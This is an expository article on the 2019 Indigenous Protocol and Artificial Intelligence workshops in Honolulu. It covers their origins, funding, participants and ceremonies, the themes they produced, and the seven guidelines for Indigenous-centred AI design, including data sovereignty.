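# Indigenous-led workshops producing protocols for designing AI systems

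## What the workshops were and the terms they use

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops were two meetings in Honolulu in 2019, at which Indigenous technologists, artists, scholars and language keepers discussed how their peoples should relate to AI. Jason Edward Lewis, a professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal, organised the first with Angie Abdilla, founder of the Australian consultancy Old Ways, New, and ʻŌiwi Parker Jones of the University of Oxford. The historian Noelani Arista, the artist Suzanne Kite and the doctoral student Michelle Brown helped with that meeting and ran the second with Lewis. The participants came from Native Hawaiian, Māori, Samoan, Aboriginal Australian, Basque and Native North American communities, and a few non-Indigenous colleagues joined them. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's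 *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) was the workshops' main product. It is a collection of about 200 pages containing design guidelines, essays, stories, poems and an account of a prototype language app that five participants built. A six-year research program, Abundant Intelligences, followed in 2023.

The workshops were a value-setting process, an organised procedure for deciding which values an AI system should respect. AI developers have their own procedures, such as the public-input exercise, a survey, vote or deliberation in which a developer, or a partner it funds, asks members of the public how its models should behave. The developer frames the question and decides what to do with the answers, whereas the participants in Honolulu asked themselves what their relationship with AI should be from an Indigenous perspective.

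### From a robotics class to a research program

The working group says many origin stories could be told about the workshops. One begins in November 2014, when Abdilla ran a one-day robotics class for twenty Indigenous children, aged 8 to 12, from Glebe Primary School in inner Sydney. The children built small wheeled robots from Lego kits and drew a chalk map of Aboriginal Sydney in a courtyard. The map showed the Eora nation, on whose land they stood, and its neighbours the Dharug, the Dharawal and the Guringai. The children then programmed the robots to drive a course across the boundaries. People follow protocol to acknowledge crossing from one nation's country into another's, and the teachers used these rules to explain the rules of code.

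*Indigenous Knowledge Systems and Pattern Thinking* (Abdilla and Fitch, 2017) described the class and asked whether Indigenous knowledge might change how robots and AI are designed, as well as how the subject is taught. Robert Fitch, a non-Indigenous roboticist at the University of Sydney, contributed the technical side of the dialogue. Abdilla explains that custodians pass on oral lore in a strict, compressed form so that it stays true and relevant. Fitch compares this to robots on a narrow wireless link, which do best to send only what matters to the receiver at that moment. The paper is better evidence about teaching than about AI. Mentors, teachers and the academic adviser judged the day a great success, though the adviser was Fitch himself. The robots ran on standard kits with standard software, and nobody built a machine that worked on different principles. The paper contributed a comparison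 between two kinds of rule, which the Honolulu organisers took much further.

The next step came from an essay contest. Arista forwarded Lewis a call for replies to *Resisting Reduction*, a 2017 manifesto by the technologist Joi Ito, and the two wrote one with Kite, who is Lakota, and Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree. Their essay, *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, July 2018), proposed that people might come to treat AI systems as kin.

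By then the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) had opened an international call for workshops on AI and society. In October CIFAR (2018) announced four winning teams, which shared $270,000. One consisted of Lewis, Abdilla, Parker Jones and Fox Harrell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; the others proposed to study military AI, children online, and democracy. According to the University of Guelph's notice of the program, a team could receive up to C$80,000 for two workshops. CIFAR also required each team to produce a publication for policymakers and the wider public, so the position paper, which includes poetry, exists partly to meet a grant condition. Abdilla's firm, Old Ways, New, says it co-founded and funded the working group in 2018. The working group lists CIFAR as its main funder and the firm as one of several supplementary funders.

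The first workshop, on 1 and 2 March 2019, was a discussion. The second was a residency from 26 May to 2 June, where a smaller group drafted most of the position paper, though a CIFAR listing gives the end date as 1 June. The paper is dated 30 January 2020, and Davidson (2020) reported its publication for CIFAR on 9 July.

On its website, the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group counts two workshops, both in 2019. The group also describes a discussion lasting 20 months. Counted back from January 2020, that period begins in the spring of 2018, around the time of the CIFAR call, and includes a long stretch of planning before anyone flew to Honolulu. The events the group lists for 2020 are talks by Lewis and two online workshops in December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Members of the group organised or spoke at the NeurIPS workshops, but those were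 conference sessions open to a different public. Later meetings revived the name. Old Ways, New ran an "incubator" in March 2021, and the Australian Network for Art and Technology held a session in Brisbane in June 2024 titled *Indigenous Protocols for Artificial Intelligence (IP//AI) Workshop #3*.

The longest-running successor is Abundant Intelligences, whose current funding runs from 1 March 2023 to 28 February 2029. Lewis directs it with the Māori linguist Hēmi Whaanga, who attended both Honolulu workshops.

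### Two meanings of protocol

The working group writes that in Indigenous settings, protocol means guidelines for "initiating, maintaining and evolving relationships". These relationships may be with people, animals, rocks or the wind. Protocol covers both formal ceremony, such as the one Hawaiian hosts held to open the first workshop, and everyday conduct, such as that between a grandparent and a grandchild. Each nation, and often each community, has its own protocol. Protocol also governs how people may use, record and pass on traditional knowledge, which matters for AI, which learns from recordings and texts.

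In computing, a protocol is an agreed standard for exchanging data, such as the one that lets a web browser communicate with a server. The working group points out that such standards both describe and prescribe. They set out what a system must do to communicate, and whoever writes them decides what counts as data, which operations are worth performing and what makes an exchange successful. A technical protocol therefore reflects somebody's idea of proper behaviour, as a ceremonial one does. The group adds a laboratory sense, the step-by-step method of an experiment, and cites researchers who drew on tikanga, the Māori body of customary knowledge and practice, to write rules for handling human brain tissue. That case interests the group because it had already combined the laboratory and ceremonial meanings in one document.

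The working group bases its central claim about developers on this resemblance. Developers may think they are building a product or a tool, but "they are actually building a relationship to which they should attend". Suppose a developer collects recordings of elders to train a speech system. Caroline Running Wolf, a Crow contributor whom Davidson interviewed, says that for Indigenous communities such data are "the sacred stories and voices of our ancestors". If the developer's data format has no field for who may hear a story, the developer has set the terms between the elders, their descendants and the company, probably without noticing. In the group's view, every system has such terms, and developers can only choose whether to set them deliberately and with the people they affect.

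All of this is compatible with regarding an AI system as an object through which people deal with one another, but the working group also leaves room for the AI system to be one of the parties itself. At the workshops, the organisers asked, as an open question, whether AI systems should have a place in a community's existing relationships and, if so, how a community would bring them in.

### Relations

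That question depends on the older idea of *relationality*, the view that beings exist and know through their relationships, so that duties follow from relationships. Pechawis gives an example from the Plains Cree language, which sorts everything into animate and inanimate. Certain toys are animate only while a child is playing with them, so what the toy is depends on what is going on between it and the child. Lewis and colleagues quote the Blackfoot philosopher Leroy Little Bear, who takes knowledge to be a person's relationship to everything in creation, rather than a stock of facts that would be equally true from anywhere. The Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr. describes the duties in terms of respect, which for him means disciplining oneself to act responsibly towards other forms of life and seeking agreements with them.

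The *circle of relationships* is the set of humans, animals, plants, places and other beings to whom a community recognises duties. Communities have ways of bringing someone new into the circle. The Lakota huŋká ceremony, for example, makes two people relatives of each other and of everyone who has gone through the ceremony before them. It calls for presents and a feast, and according to one ethnographer, anyone who wants the ceremony should first consider whether he can provide them.

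*Non-human relations* are animals, plants, land, water, stones and spirits that a community regards as kin and to whom it owes duties. In the Hawaiian account, the kalo (taro) plant grew from the buried body of Hāloa, a stillborn child of the sky father, and a second child took his elder brother's name. Hawaiians therefore regard kalo, their staple food, as family. Because of this kinship, they refrain from arguing at a meal while poi, a paste pounded from kalo, is present.

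### The complaint about AI ethics declarations

The workshops came just after a run of official statements on AI ethics. The working group names four: the 2017 edition of the design guidelines of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), and, from 2018, the Montreal Declaration, the Toronto Declaration and a European declaration of cooperation on AI. Its first objection is that they place human flourishing above all else. The IEEE makes human well-being the goal of AI development, and Lewis and colleagues had already criticised Ito for approving of this in a manifesto that otherwise insisted on the connectedness of everything. The group says none of the four challenges the "fundamental anthropocentrism" of Western science and technology. "Western" here means rationalist, instrumental and individualist ways of thinking from Europe and North America. The criticism is fair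 to the IEEE but slightly unfair to the Montreal Declaration, whose first principle concerns the well-being of all sentient beings, although that principle still leaves out rivers and stones.

The objection rests on a historical argument. Indigenous people, Lewis and colleagues write, know what it is like "to be declared non-human by scientist and preacher alike". If people believe that whatever is not human exists for use, then whoever decides what counts as human decides who may be used. A defender of the declarations could answer that this history is a reason to define "human" broadly and enforce that definition without exception, which is roughly the purpose of human rights, and that duties to land or machines need a separate argument. Kite's part of the essay contains a reply, which is that any definition excludes something, and people who learn to dominate what is excluded carry the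 habit elsewhere. The essay supports this idea about human psychology only with the history of slavery and colonisation, not with more systematic evidence. A reader's view of the whole critique should perhaps depend on whether they accept this claim.

The second objection concerns culture. The working group says that the drafters of declarations treat cultural values as one set among many, to be weighed only after the supposedly universal ones, and that Indigenous peoples have often seen outsiders use universal ethics to push Indigenous values aside. In his essay for the position paper, Whaanga reviewed a number of these codes and found fairness, intelligibility, privacy and the common good, but hardly any discussion of Indigenous rights. The one exception he noted was a report from the Australian Council of Learned Academies. He presents this as his reading and gives no count, so it is better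 evidence of a pattern than of how widespread the pattern is.

### Nobody's representatives

The working group is just as wary of generalising about Indigenous people. "A single 'Indigenous perspective' does not exist", it writes, because ways of knowing come from particular territories and their histories, and scholars who blended them together have done damage. The members add that none of them speaks for their own community or for Indigenous peoples as a whole, and the 2018 essay includes almost the same disclaimer. Arista told the University of Hawaiʻi that "there is no one-size fits all indigeneity". The group chose the position paper's mixed form for this reason and labelled its guidelines "v.1" because it expected particular nations to rewrite them.

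The disclaimer partly conflicts with other claims the same people make. Lewis and colleagues say that Indigenous epistemologies (accounts of what knowledge is and how people acquire it) are "much better at respectfully accommodating the non-human", which is a general claim about many peoples. They narrow it by using "Indigenous" to mean frameworks from North America and the Pacific that have some similarities, and they admit they do not know whether such frameworks can scale into general guidelines.

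Most participants already did work that combined Indigenous culture and digital technology, so people who want nothing to do with AI had little voice in the Honolulu workshops. The working group says its position paper is no substitute for lasting relationships with specific communities, so a company that follows the guidelines has not consulted anyone by doing so.

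## How the two 2019 workshops were run

### The guest list

Most participants already worked with technology because the organisers had looked for people who did. Lewis, Abdilla and Parker Jones took a year to design the first workshop. According to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, they considered professional and community practice, gender, geography and career stage when looking for participants. They expected about twenty participants when the event was announced on the group's web page, *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops*, but thirty-five people accepted.

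Several participants came through personal connections. Megan Kelleher, a Barada and Gabalbara doctoral student who was comparing Indigenous knowledge systems with blockchain (a shared digital ledger), knew Abdilla through LinkedIn. Peter-Lucas Jones, general manager of a Māori tribal broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had met Parker Jones at Oxford in 2018, and wrote a couple of paragraphs about what he could contribute. His partner, the Hawaiian engineer Keoni Mahelona, also came, as did Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist, and all three worked on the same Māori speech-recognition project. Kite was Lewis's doctoral student. Skawennati, a Mohawk artist, is Lewis's wife and has worked with him for two decades. Choosing people through personal ties makes sense for a group who think that knowledge depends on relationships, and who meant to discuss things they would not tell strangers.

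The organisers described the workshops as *Indigenous-determined spaces*, meetings in which Indigenous people hold the majority and set the agenda and the rules. Lewis told Radical AI, a podcast about technology and power, that five of the 35 participants were not Indigenous. The attendance list and biographies in the position paper suggest the number was closer to eight, if the two CIFAR staff are counted. The others include Harrell, the MIT professor on the grant; a lawyer who specialises in new technology; and a Colombian-born painter.

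The organisers say they began with an "internal" conversation so that the talk would start from the concerns of their own communities and stay there, rather than address a "global" or "general" community they would have had to imagine. They also knew that Indigenous voices are easily lost in global policy discussions, and that outsiders often misuse Indigenous ideas by misunderstanding them or picking out the parts that suit them. Arista told the University of Hawaiʻi that people could let down their guard and did not have to explain or educate all the time. Lewis said on the podcast that in most technical settings he first has to account for himself as an Indigenous person, whereas in Honolulu people could go straight to the differences between, say, Cree and Māori approaches. Arista and Lewis were praising an event they helped organise, but Jones, who was a guest, also said in his interview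 that he expected more from a meeting run by Indigenous people than from the Indigenous conferences that outsiders organise. Before the workshop, Parker Jones wrote that he hoped the conversation would go on to include more non-Indigenous AI researchers.

Artists made up a large part of the group, by design. The working group explains that many Indigenous peoples regard art as a main way of communicating knowledge, perhaps the main way, so leaving out artists would have meant leaving out people who hold knowledge. It adds that imagining new futures requires people who are good at imagining. The organisers also insisted on including several generations, from undergraduates and doctoral students to elders. The remaining participants were technologists, scientists, policy experts, language keepers and *knowledge keepers*, people whom a community recognises as holding and passing on its traditional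 knowledge. Some knew very little about AI. Melanie Cheung, a Māori neuroscientist, wrote beforehand that she had never thought about it very deeply.

### Money and place

The funders included CIFAR, Abdilla's firm, Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, and Lewis's research group, the Initiative for Indigenous Futures. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa lent rooms. The CIFAR program behind the main grant is part of a $125 million Canadian government strategy on AI, and Facebook and the foundation of the Royal Bank of Canada also support it. Facebook's support is awkward because Whaanga's essay in the position paper gives the harvesting of Facebook profiles by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica as an example of modern colonialism. Nothing suggests that a sponsor tried to influence the text, and the inclusion of Whaanga's essay is some evidence that none did.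 CIFAR staff helped with travel and attended the first workshop. Lewis told Radical AI that CIFAR accepted a mixed collection when the group said the usual policy paper did not fit. The organisers had promised a white paper in their announcement.

The organisers chose Hawaiʻi partly because three of the founders, Arista, Lewis and Parker Jones, are Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiian), which made it possible to organise the meetings at fairly short notice. The islands are also about halfway between North America and the participants from Australia and Aotearoa (New Zealand), so nobody had an unfair share of the travel. The organisers also expected discussion there to start from confidence. The working group says the colonial picture of Indigenous people as primitive, and so unable to contribute to modern technology, has been much less influential in Hawaiʻi, where people talk readily about their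 ancestors as explorers and experimenters. Hawaiʻi also has one of the world's largest concentrations of Indigenous programmers and engineers, some of whom use the Hawaiian language in their code.

### Ceremony and the two rules

The first workshop opened on Friday 1 March 2019 at Ka Waiwai, a Hawaiian cultural centre in Honolulu. Ty Kāwika Tengan, an anthropologist at the University of Hawaiʻi, assisted by two Hawaiian students, performed a ceremony with ʻawa, a drink made from the root of a Pacific pepper plant. The working group says the ceremony grounded the conversation in the territory where it took place and reminded everyone of their relationships and obligations to their communities. On the second morning Kekuhi Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani, a Hawaiian teacher and chanter, taught the group the chant *E Hō Mai* and led them in it to clear their minds for working together.

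The first session after the introductions was about protecting Indigenous cultural knowledge. The organisers scheduled the subject three times, for about two hours in all, including at the end of both days. Many participants were worried about appropriation and wanted to settle how the group would share what people said. They agreed that the audio recordings would be for internal use only, and that everybody would review the position paper before publication to make sure it didn't reveal knowledge that needed to stay among the participants.

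If a language keeper explained a design idea through a story that only her own people should hear in full, the rules kept any transcript of it from circulating, and she could have material removed if an author used too much of the story in a draft. The review let each participant check what was disclosed, but it did not require everyone to agree with the text. The rules covered the recordings and the paper. The group apparently relied on trust for what people might repeat at home or build afterwards. Jones, who distrusts open-source sharing with outsiders, thought Indigenous people could extend such trust to one another because they had been through similar things.

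The meeting was not sealed off altogether. On the Friday evening the organisers held a public event at Ka Waiwai with ʻawa and food.

### A gathering fifty to a hundred years ahead

On Friday afternoon the participants split into five groups for a one-hour exercise that Brown had written. She asked them to imagine a gathering of their own community 50 to 100 years in the future, at which people interact with some object or entity as part of their relations with particular AI systems. The groups had to say what the thing was, what it was made of, how the community engaged with it, and how it connected to the community's pasts and presents.

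Participants have to describe an object, its material and its users in a place they know. Their descriptions will contain values even though the prompt doesn't ask for any, and others can then argue about something concrete. The organisers published no record of what each group came up with, but one idea from the workshops illustrates this. Māori participants, worried about how knowledge would reach their grandchildren, speculated about "holographic aunties", systems that would hold traditional knowledge and help the community pass it on. The aunt matters because of changes in family life that Jones described in an interview recorded at the first workshop. He grew up among grandmothers, great-aunts, uncles and cousins, whereas many Māori families now consist of a mother, a father and their children, and he wondered whether AI could imitate the way families used to be connected.

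Other participants refused. Lewis told Radical AI that some people said they would never do that with their own aunty. They feared that once a machine held the knowledge, the community would care less about the living people who hold it, and they thought Western societies were already going that way. The supporters answered that they knew the danger and meant to keep the living teachers as well. Both sides wanted the knowledge to survive, but they disagreed about whether a recording would help those teachers or gradually replace them.

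Before travelling, participants had also written short posts. The working group gives the question as "What is your interest in AI?", although most of the published posts answer a different one, about what the future looks like for AI. Mahelona thought the future looked bad because only rich companies could afford the data and computing power, but Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne computer scientist, pointed out that a decent machine-learning computer now cost under $1,000. He concluded that Indigenous people would either use the technology or have others use it against them. Parker Jones tried to define "Indigenous AI". He rejected defining it as AI made *by* an Indigenous person, since that would cover any algorithm an Indigenous researcher invented. He was also unhappy with AI made *for* a community, since any company could translate an app into a Native language and claim the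 label. He preferred AI in dialogue *with* a community, which lets the community decide what counts.

### Twenty-four notes, seven clusters, five themes

The group discussed these posts together with the results of the exercise, and someone took notes. The working group published the list as it stood, unsorted. It has 24 entries. Some are principles ("we don't own any of the data"), some are technical puzzles, such as how to build cultural concepts into a programming language, and one is a joke about sufficiently advanced technology. Late that afternoon the participants sorted the material into seven clusters:

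- what ethics means in AI
- how directives and protocols relate to purpose
- the ontologies (accounts of what exists) that people use to build systems
- access and power
- governance
- prototypes
- a cluster with the open title "AI as…"

On Saturday morning, the participants met at a university visualisation laboratory, where they formed seven groups, discussed the clusters and condensed them into five themes. They spent the afternoon on the themes and on plans for further work.

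| Theme | Words attached to it on 2 March | Aim in the position paper |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software sovereignty | Ceremony, integrity, trust, *kuleana* (responsibility) | Control the AI systems people use, so that they can trust them to help with duties to their communities |
| How to build anything ethically | Kinship, respect | Design and build AI that reflects kinship with non-human beings |
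| Language, landscape and culture | Space, time, place | Build in respect for territory, and for the languages that grow from it, so that AI helps people care for land |
| Art practice as value practice | Healing, cultural grounding | Use art to picture how AI should develop, so that developers can understand Indigenous values and apply them |
| AI as *skabe* (helper) | Reciprocity, gratitude | Find a middle way between AI as slave and AI as tyrant, in which people and AI support each other |

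The five themes differ in kind. Sovereignty is a political aim, art is a method, and the helper is a picture of what AI might be. The group used the themes mainly as prompts for writing, so the mix mattered less than it would in a list of values. The residency in May took up the concerns of the first workshop, and Kite's essay in the position paper has one of the themes as its title.

The idea of AI as a helper appeared at every stage. It began as a note about the Anishinaabe *oskabewis*, or skabe, a person who assists unobtrusively at ceremonies and whom the community respects. When the participants made the clusters, the Anishinaabe word disappeared, leaving "AI as a helper: revitalization and preservation" next to AI as medicine and AI as archive and translator. This was a narrower idea of a helper, close to a tool for saving languages. On Saturday the word returned as the name of a theme,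 now with reciprocity and gratitude attached. Gratitude may have come from a different note, which compared thanking a system with thanking a relative. The names of the themes did not mention medicine or archiving. Lewis later described the idea of a helper as including the obligations that people would owe such helpers.

The sorting condensed the notes, dropping a people's own word and then restoring it. By the end, the idea also included what humans owe, which was not in the first note. The theme uses one nation's term as the heading for something common to all, in a project that warns against blending Indigenous traditions. The biographies identify only one participant, the artist Scott Benesiinaabandan, as Anishinaabe, and the working group's own list of participating communities omits the Anishinaabe.

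Governance was one of the two largest clusters, with ten entries, including *data sovereignty* (a people's right to control how data about them and their knowledge is collected, held and used), responsibilities to AI, and whether rules should be legally binding or only ethical. No theme is named after governance, but part of the cluster went into the sovereignty theme, and governance and data sovereignty both reappear in the position paper's guidelines. None of the themes includes the question of whether rules should be legally binding. The cluster also had an entry on the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) method of reaching consensus. Before the workshop, Skawennati had suggested that someone might teach an AI system her ancestors' way of making decisions. The idea ended up as a brief mention in an essay by Lewis, who imagines governance software modelled on Haudenosaunee politics.

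The five themes reflect the doubts about AI least. One of the 24 notes contains a warning that AI might dehumanise people and that elders could end up talking only to machines. Cheung had asked beforehand whether the money going into AI would do more good if spent on Indigenous health or the environment. Kelleher, in her interview, asked whether Indigenous people had any choice about taking part in AI at all. All five themes concern how to build AI, control it or live with it, and none covers whether a community should do without it. People invited for their interest in technology may have cared less about that question, but it did come up, and the published record does not explain why it went no further.

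### Writing in two rented houses

The second workshop, a residency, began twelve weeks later in two private houses in the Kāhala area of Honolulu. Its participant list has 13 names, all of them from the first workshop and apparently all Indigenous. Abdilla and Parker Jones, two of the three people who had designed the first workshop, are not on it, and neither are Jones and Mahelona. The position paper includes an essay by Ashley Cordes, a Coquille scholar of digital media who is also not on the list, so contributors did not have to attend the residency.

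The working group kept the agenda loose. On most days people wrote from nine until four, reported to each other for an hour and had dinner together. Wednesday afternoon was free for an outing. The schedule ended with a planning session and a barbecue to which anyone could come. The participants worked in three groups:

- the prototype group built Hua Kiʻi, the language app
- the vignette group wrote individual pieces that imagine particular AI systems
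- the context group wrote the background texts and organised the position paper as a whole

Arista told the University of Hawaiʻi that working, eating and going to the beach together became the basis for good relations and the foundation of the work. The participants held that a technology is only as good as the relationships behind it, so they could hardly have drafted their text by email. The residency gave 13 of them a week together, which the first workshop had not. Kelleher said that two days had not been long enough, and Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani doubted that two days could be.

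### The workshops as a future imaginary

In an essay in the position paper, Lewis treats the meetings as a *future imaginary*, a shared picture of a wanted future, made through stories, art or design, that guides present work. He borrows the phrase "practicing the future together" from the American writer adrienne maree brown. He argues, roughly, that people build what they have managed to imagine, and that Indigenous people seldom get a place to imagine technology on their own terms. In Honolulu they could ask who would make a device, how it would behave as a relation in the community, and whether it would be there for descendants seven generations away. Lewis writes that those who worked in the technology industry were relieved to have these questions in place of the usual ones.

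One passage of the essay goes through a computer layer by layer, from silicon to chips, networks, programming languages and applications. Lewis argues that each layer is the product of some culture, so another culture could have made it differently. He imagines chips made with the care a Lakota community takes in raising a sweat lodge, a programming language that reflects Crow ideas of data and process, and pattern-recognition software taught the way Aboriginal people create songlines. Hawaiian participants had described asking permission and giving thanks when making a fishing net, and the group discussed this as a model for making hardware.

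The visual artists used the same method, but worked in the room. Sergio Garzon, the painter, and Kūpono Duncan, a Hawaiian muralist who joined on the second day, listened and drew while the others talked, and their pictures became reference points in the discussion. Kari Noe, a Hawaiian animator and computer science student, later illustrated the vignettes in consultation with their writers.

A sceptical engineer could fairly reply that nobody knows how a Crow programming language would differ from Python, or whether the difference would matter to its users. Lewis does not try to settle this, and the app is the only thing built at the workshops that could test it, and only on a small scale. The imagined examples only help readers notice that somebody chose the present design. The essay also reads as a celebration. It mentions the holographic aunties as one of the participants' ideas but leaves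 out the objections, which Lewis described freely on the podcast.

### No vote, no sample, no mandate

Participants were not chosen at random and did not vote. Authors signed their own contributions, and nobody had to endorse the whole position paper. But Lewis told Radical AI that the writers also tried to produce a few texts that everyone could "sign off on". These texts, including the introduction and the guidelines, appear without an author's name. The workshop description includes no formal procedure for reaching that agreement beyond the general review before publication.

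There were good reasons not to vote. The participants came from some fifteen peoples, each with authority over its own protocol, and a majority of the others has no standing to overrule one of them. A vote in favour of holographic aunties, for example, would not have settled whether a Māori family or the Coquille should accept them. A random sample has a similar problem, since somebody must first decide which population it represents. If that population were the world's Indigenous people, most places would go to Asia, Africa and Latin America, regions with no communities on the working group's list. Hardly anybody in such a sample would have been able to train a speech-recognition model. Choosing people by invitation was probably the better way to produce ideas.

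Taking part in the workshops gave nobody a mandate. Jones said at the first one that participants were there to take the ideas home and see whether people were ready to engage, not to make decisions on behalf of their people. Lewis says that the participants did talk to their communities between March and May. That step matters most to the project's legitimacy, because it is the only one that reached beyond the invited group. It is also the least documented, since the workshop description does not record who was consulted, what they thought, or whether anyone's draft changed as a result.

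The other weakness is that the record omits the reasons for the choices made. Readers can compare the 24 notes with the clusters and themes, which is more than most working groups allow, but they cannot see who moved an idea or argued against one. The voting platforms that AI developers have used at least record a count. The rule about recordings explains some of these gaps. A full transcript might have exposed exactly what the participants had agreed to protect, and people talk more carefully when they expect publication. But a sentence on why governance was no longer a theme, or on what became of the worry about elders and machines, would not have revealed any sacred knowledge.

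## The seven guidelines, and who has used them

The participants included governance in their guidelines, although it had been dropped from the five themes. "Guidelines for Indigenous-centred AI Design v.1" lists seven guidelines over three pages near the front of the position paper. The working group wrote them for any person, company, institute or government that wants to develop AI responsibly with Indigenous communities. In this document, "ethical" means in line with Indigenous ideas of a good life. The group expects the guidelines to be useful outside work with Indigenous communities too, because it thinks every AI system expresses somebody's cultural values.

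The guidelines are voluntary, since they are for people who wish to act on them. This answers by default the question of whether rules should be legally binding, which was raised earlier but left out of the five themes. Almost every instruction uses "should" or "need", and the only "must" is in the entry on data sovereignty. The guidelines still don't include the option of doing without AI, although a community that controls its data can in effect refuse any system that depends on that data.

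### From locality to data sovereignty

Under *Locality*, designers begin with a specific community and work out the system with its members, so that it can respond to that community and help care for it while still connecting to wider concerns. Developers often do the reverse, building one general system and adapting it to particular places later. A team that wants to build a speech recogniser for elders, for example, would need a community partner before it had a design. An outsider can check part of this by looking for a dated agreement and asking the community whether its members were able to change anything. The working group says its focus is on Indigenous contexts, so the guideline is best read as applying there, not as requiring every developer, such as a maker of tax software in Lisbon, to find an Indigenous partner.

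Under *relationality and reciprocity*, designers should make representing the ties between humans and non-humans a primary goal of the system. A model that forecasts timber would also have to represent the animals, the streams and the people who gather plants in the forest. Ecologists' models already do some of that. Reciprocity adds a record of what people owe, for example whether a harvest left enough for everyone else who depends on the trees. The international Group on Earth Observations (GEO, 2026) describes an Indigenous alliance within its community that wants to measure biodiversity through relationships between people and land as well as through data points. A reviewer can see whether a system has a place for such information, but only the community's knowledge keepers can judge whether it is right. The working group also includes AI systems in the circle of relationships and lets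 each community decide their status there.

*Responsibility, relevance and accountability* concerns whom a system serves. Developers normally answer to whoever is paying, but a system built by, with or for an Indigenous community should be accountable to that community first. The designer would have to write down who in the community hears about errors, who can order a change and who can switch the system off. These terms can go in a contract and are easy to check on paper, but they are only really tested when the funder and the community want different things. The guideline makes the AI system accountable and never mentions the developer. That fits the idea that an AI system might be a party to relationships, but a patient who gets a dangerous mistranslation needs a person or a company to complain to, so anyone drafting a contract from this guideline would have to name the developer.

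The broadest of the seven is *develop governance guidelines from Indigenous protocols*. The working group wants Indigenous protocol as the basis for rules on "the use, role and rights of AI entities in society", not only in Indigenous society. It says people will have to adapt old protocols and write new ones, some for a single community and some that could work across many, including non-Indigenous ones. A designer would need to find out which customary rules already cover the activity, such as who may tell a story and when, and then ask the people with authority over those rules how they apply to a machine.

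*Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (Sapignoli and Hudson, 2026) describes how Abdilla's team expressed Aboriginal cultural protocols as programming logic, or "rules as code". Maria Sapignoli is at the University of Milan. Maui Hudson, of the University of Waikato, co-founded the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which campaigns for data sovereignty, so the account is partly an insider's. Software can enforce a rule only after somebody has spelled out its exceptions, and many customary rules leave the exceptions to an elder's judgment. A reviewer could confirm that the code matches the written rule without learning whether the written rule records the custom accurately.

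*Recognise the cultural nature of all computational technology* is partly a factual claim, from which it follows that designers should know their own cultural framework, be wary of its biases and find ways to accommodate other frameworks. They could do this by listing a system's defaults and asking who would have chosen them. Many systems assume, for instance, that one account belongs to one person, or that knowledge is public unless somebody marks it private.

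Engineers may seldom do this unprompted. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 people who worked on AI at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Each interview began with the three or four of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles that mattered most in that person's work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews and human-centred values in three. Leaving out a principle doesn't mean rejecting it, and all 21 people worked for the same employer. One interviewee raised the kind of question the working group has in mind, asking whose country the data came from and whether they concerned gendered or sacred places. This guideline is the hardest of the seven to check because awareness leaves little evidence, but other people could at least dispute a published list of defaults.

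Engineers call the layers of hardware and software in a computer system the stack. The guideline *Apply ethical design to the extended stack* covers everything from the mines that supply the materials to the ground where discarded parts end up. Its core ethic is to do no harm. Kite's sweat-lodge protocol is one attempt to apply the guideline to a physical device. Much of the relevant information, including electricity use and the origin of minerals, can in principle be measured, but a small team that rents computing from a large company rarely sees the figures. Every mine also does some harm, so a designer who took the standard literally could not build a computer.

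Keolu Fox, who advocates what he calls Earth Friendly Computation, offers a more usable limit. Sapignoli and Hudson report his proposal for small data centres on tribal land in the United States, running on renewable power. His model is the Hawaiian *ahupuaʻa*, which manages land and water from the uplands to the sea as one system. People there may take what they need as long as the environment can sustain it. Somebody still has to judge what the environment can sustain, but this limit doesn't rule out every mine.

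Most teams also build on models that others trained. Tikanga in Technology, a project at the University of Waikato that Hudson led from 2020 to 2025, began by exploring new relational approaches to technology and ended up adapting existing systems. Te Taka Keegan, who headed its work on Indigenising AI, concluded that an entirely Māori generative model would cost too much. A team that adapts an existing model inherits the lower layers of the stack, along with any harm done in making them.

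*Respect and support data sovereignty* is the most concrete guideline. Under it, communities decide how anyone requests, collects, analyses and uses their data, when to share them and who holds the rights. Designers have to ask first, then build a system that can follow the community's decisions, for example by keeping a restricted recording out of the training set. The working group also wants a fundamental review of "ownership" and "property", which it regards as products of non-Indigenous law. An ordinary copyright licence could therefore be legally valid without reflecting how a community governs its knowledge.

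Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that Jones managed, shows what compliance might look like. Sapignoli and Hudson say that in ten days it collected more than 200,000 phrases from 2,500 contributors, about 300 hours of labelled speech. It holds these under its own Kaitiakitanga licence, which reserves the data for the benefit of Māori communities. Jones, Mahelona and Moses were already working on Māori speech recognition when they came to Honolulu, so the broadcaster's work may have shaped the guideline rather than the other way round. An outsider can inspect a licence, a record of consent and the location of the servers. Withdrawing consent later is harder, because a developer can delete the recordings but a model trained on them usually keeps what it learned until someone retrains it.

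### The danger behind the seventh guideline

Whaanga's *AI*, an essay in the position paper, gives the fullest account of what data sovereignty should prevent. The question in its subtitle, whether AI is a new revolution or "the new colonizer for Indigenous peoples", came from Professor Rangi Matamua, who raised it at a gathering of cultural and technological experts in Aotearoa. In answer, Whaanga argues that Indigenous peoples have built up knowledge over generations and keep it in songs, place names, genealogies and ceremonies, most of which depend on a language. At least half of the world's languages may die out by the end of the century, and a people that loses its language loses its history and identity, and finally its power.

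Whaanga then widens the meaning of colonisation beyond seizing land. He follows the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o in thinking that economic and political control is never complete until it reaches how people see themselves. AI could serve this kind of control because companies can harvest a people's knowledge without asking, and because a technology that everyone uses can make cultures more alike. Whaanga doesn't claim that either outcome is certain, and he says that no single paper could settle the question.

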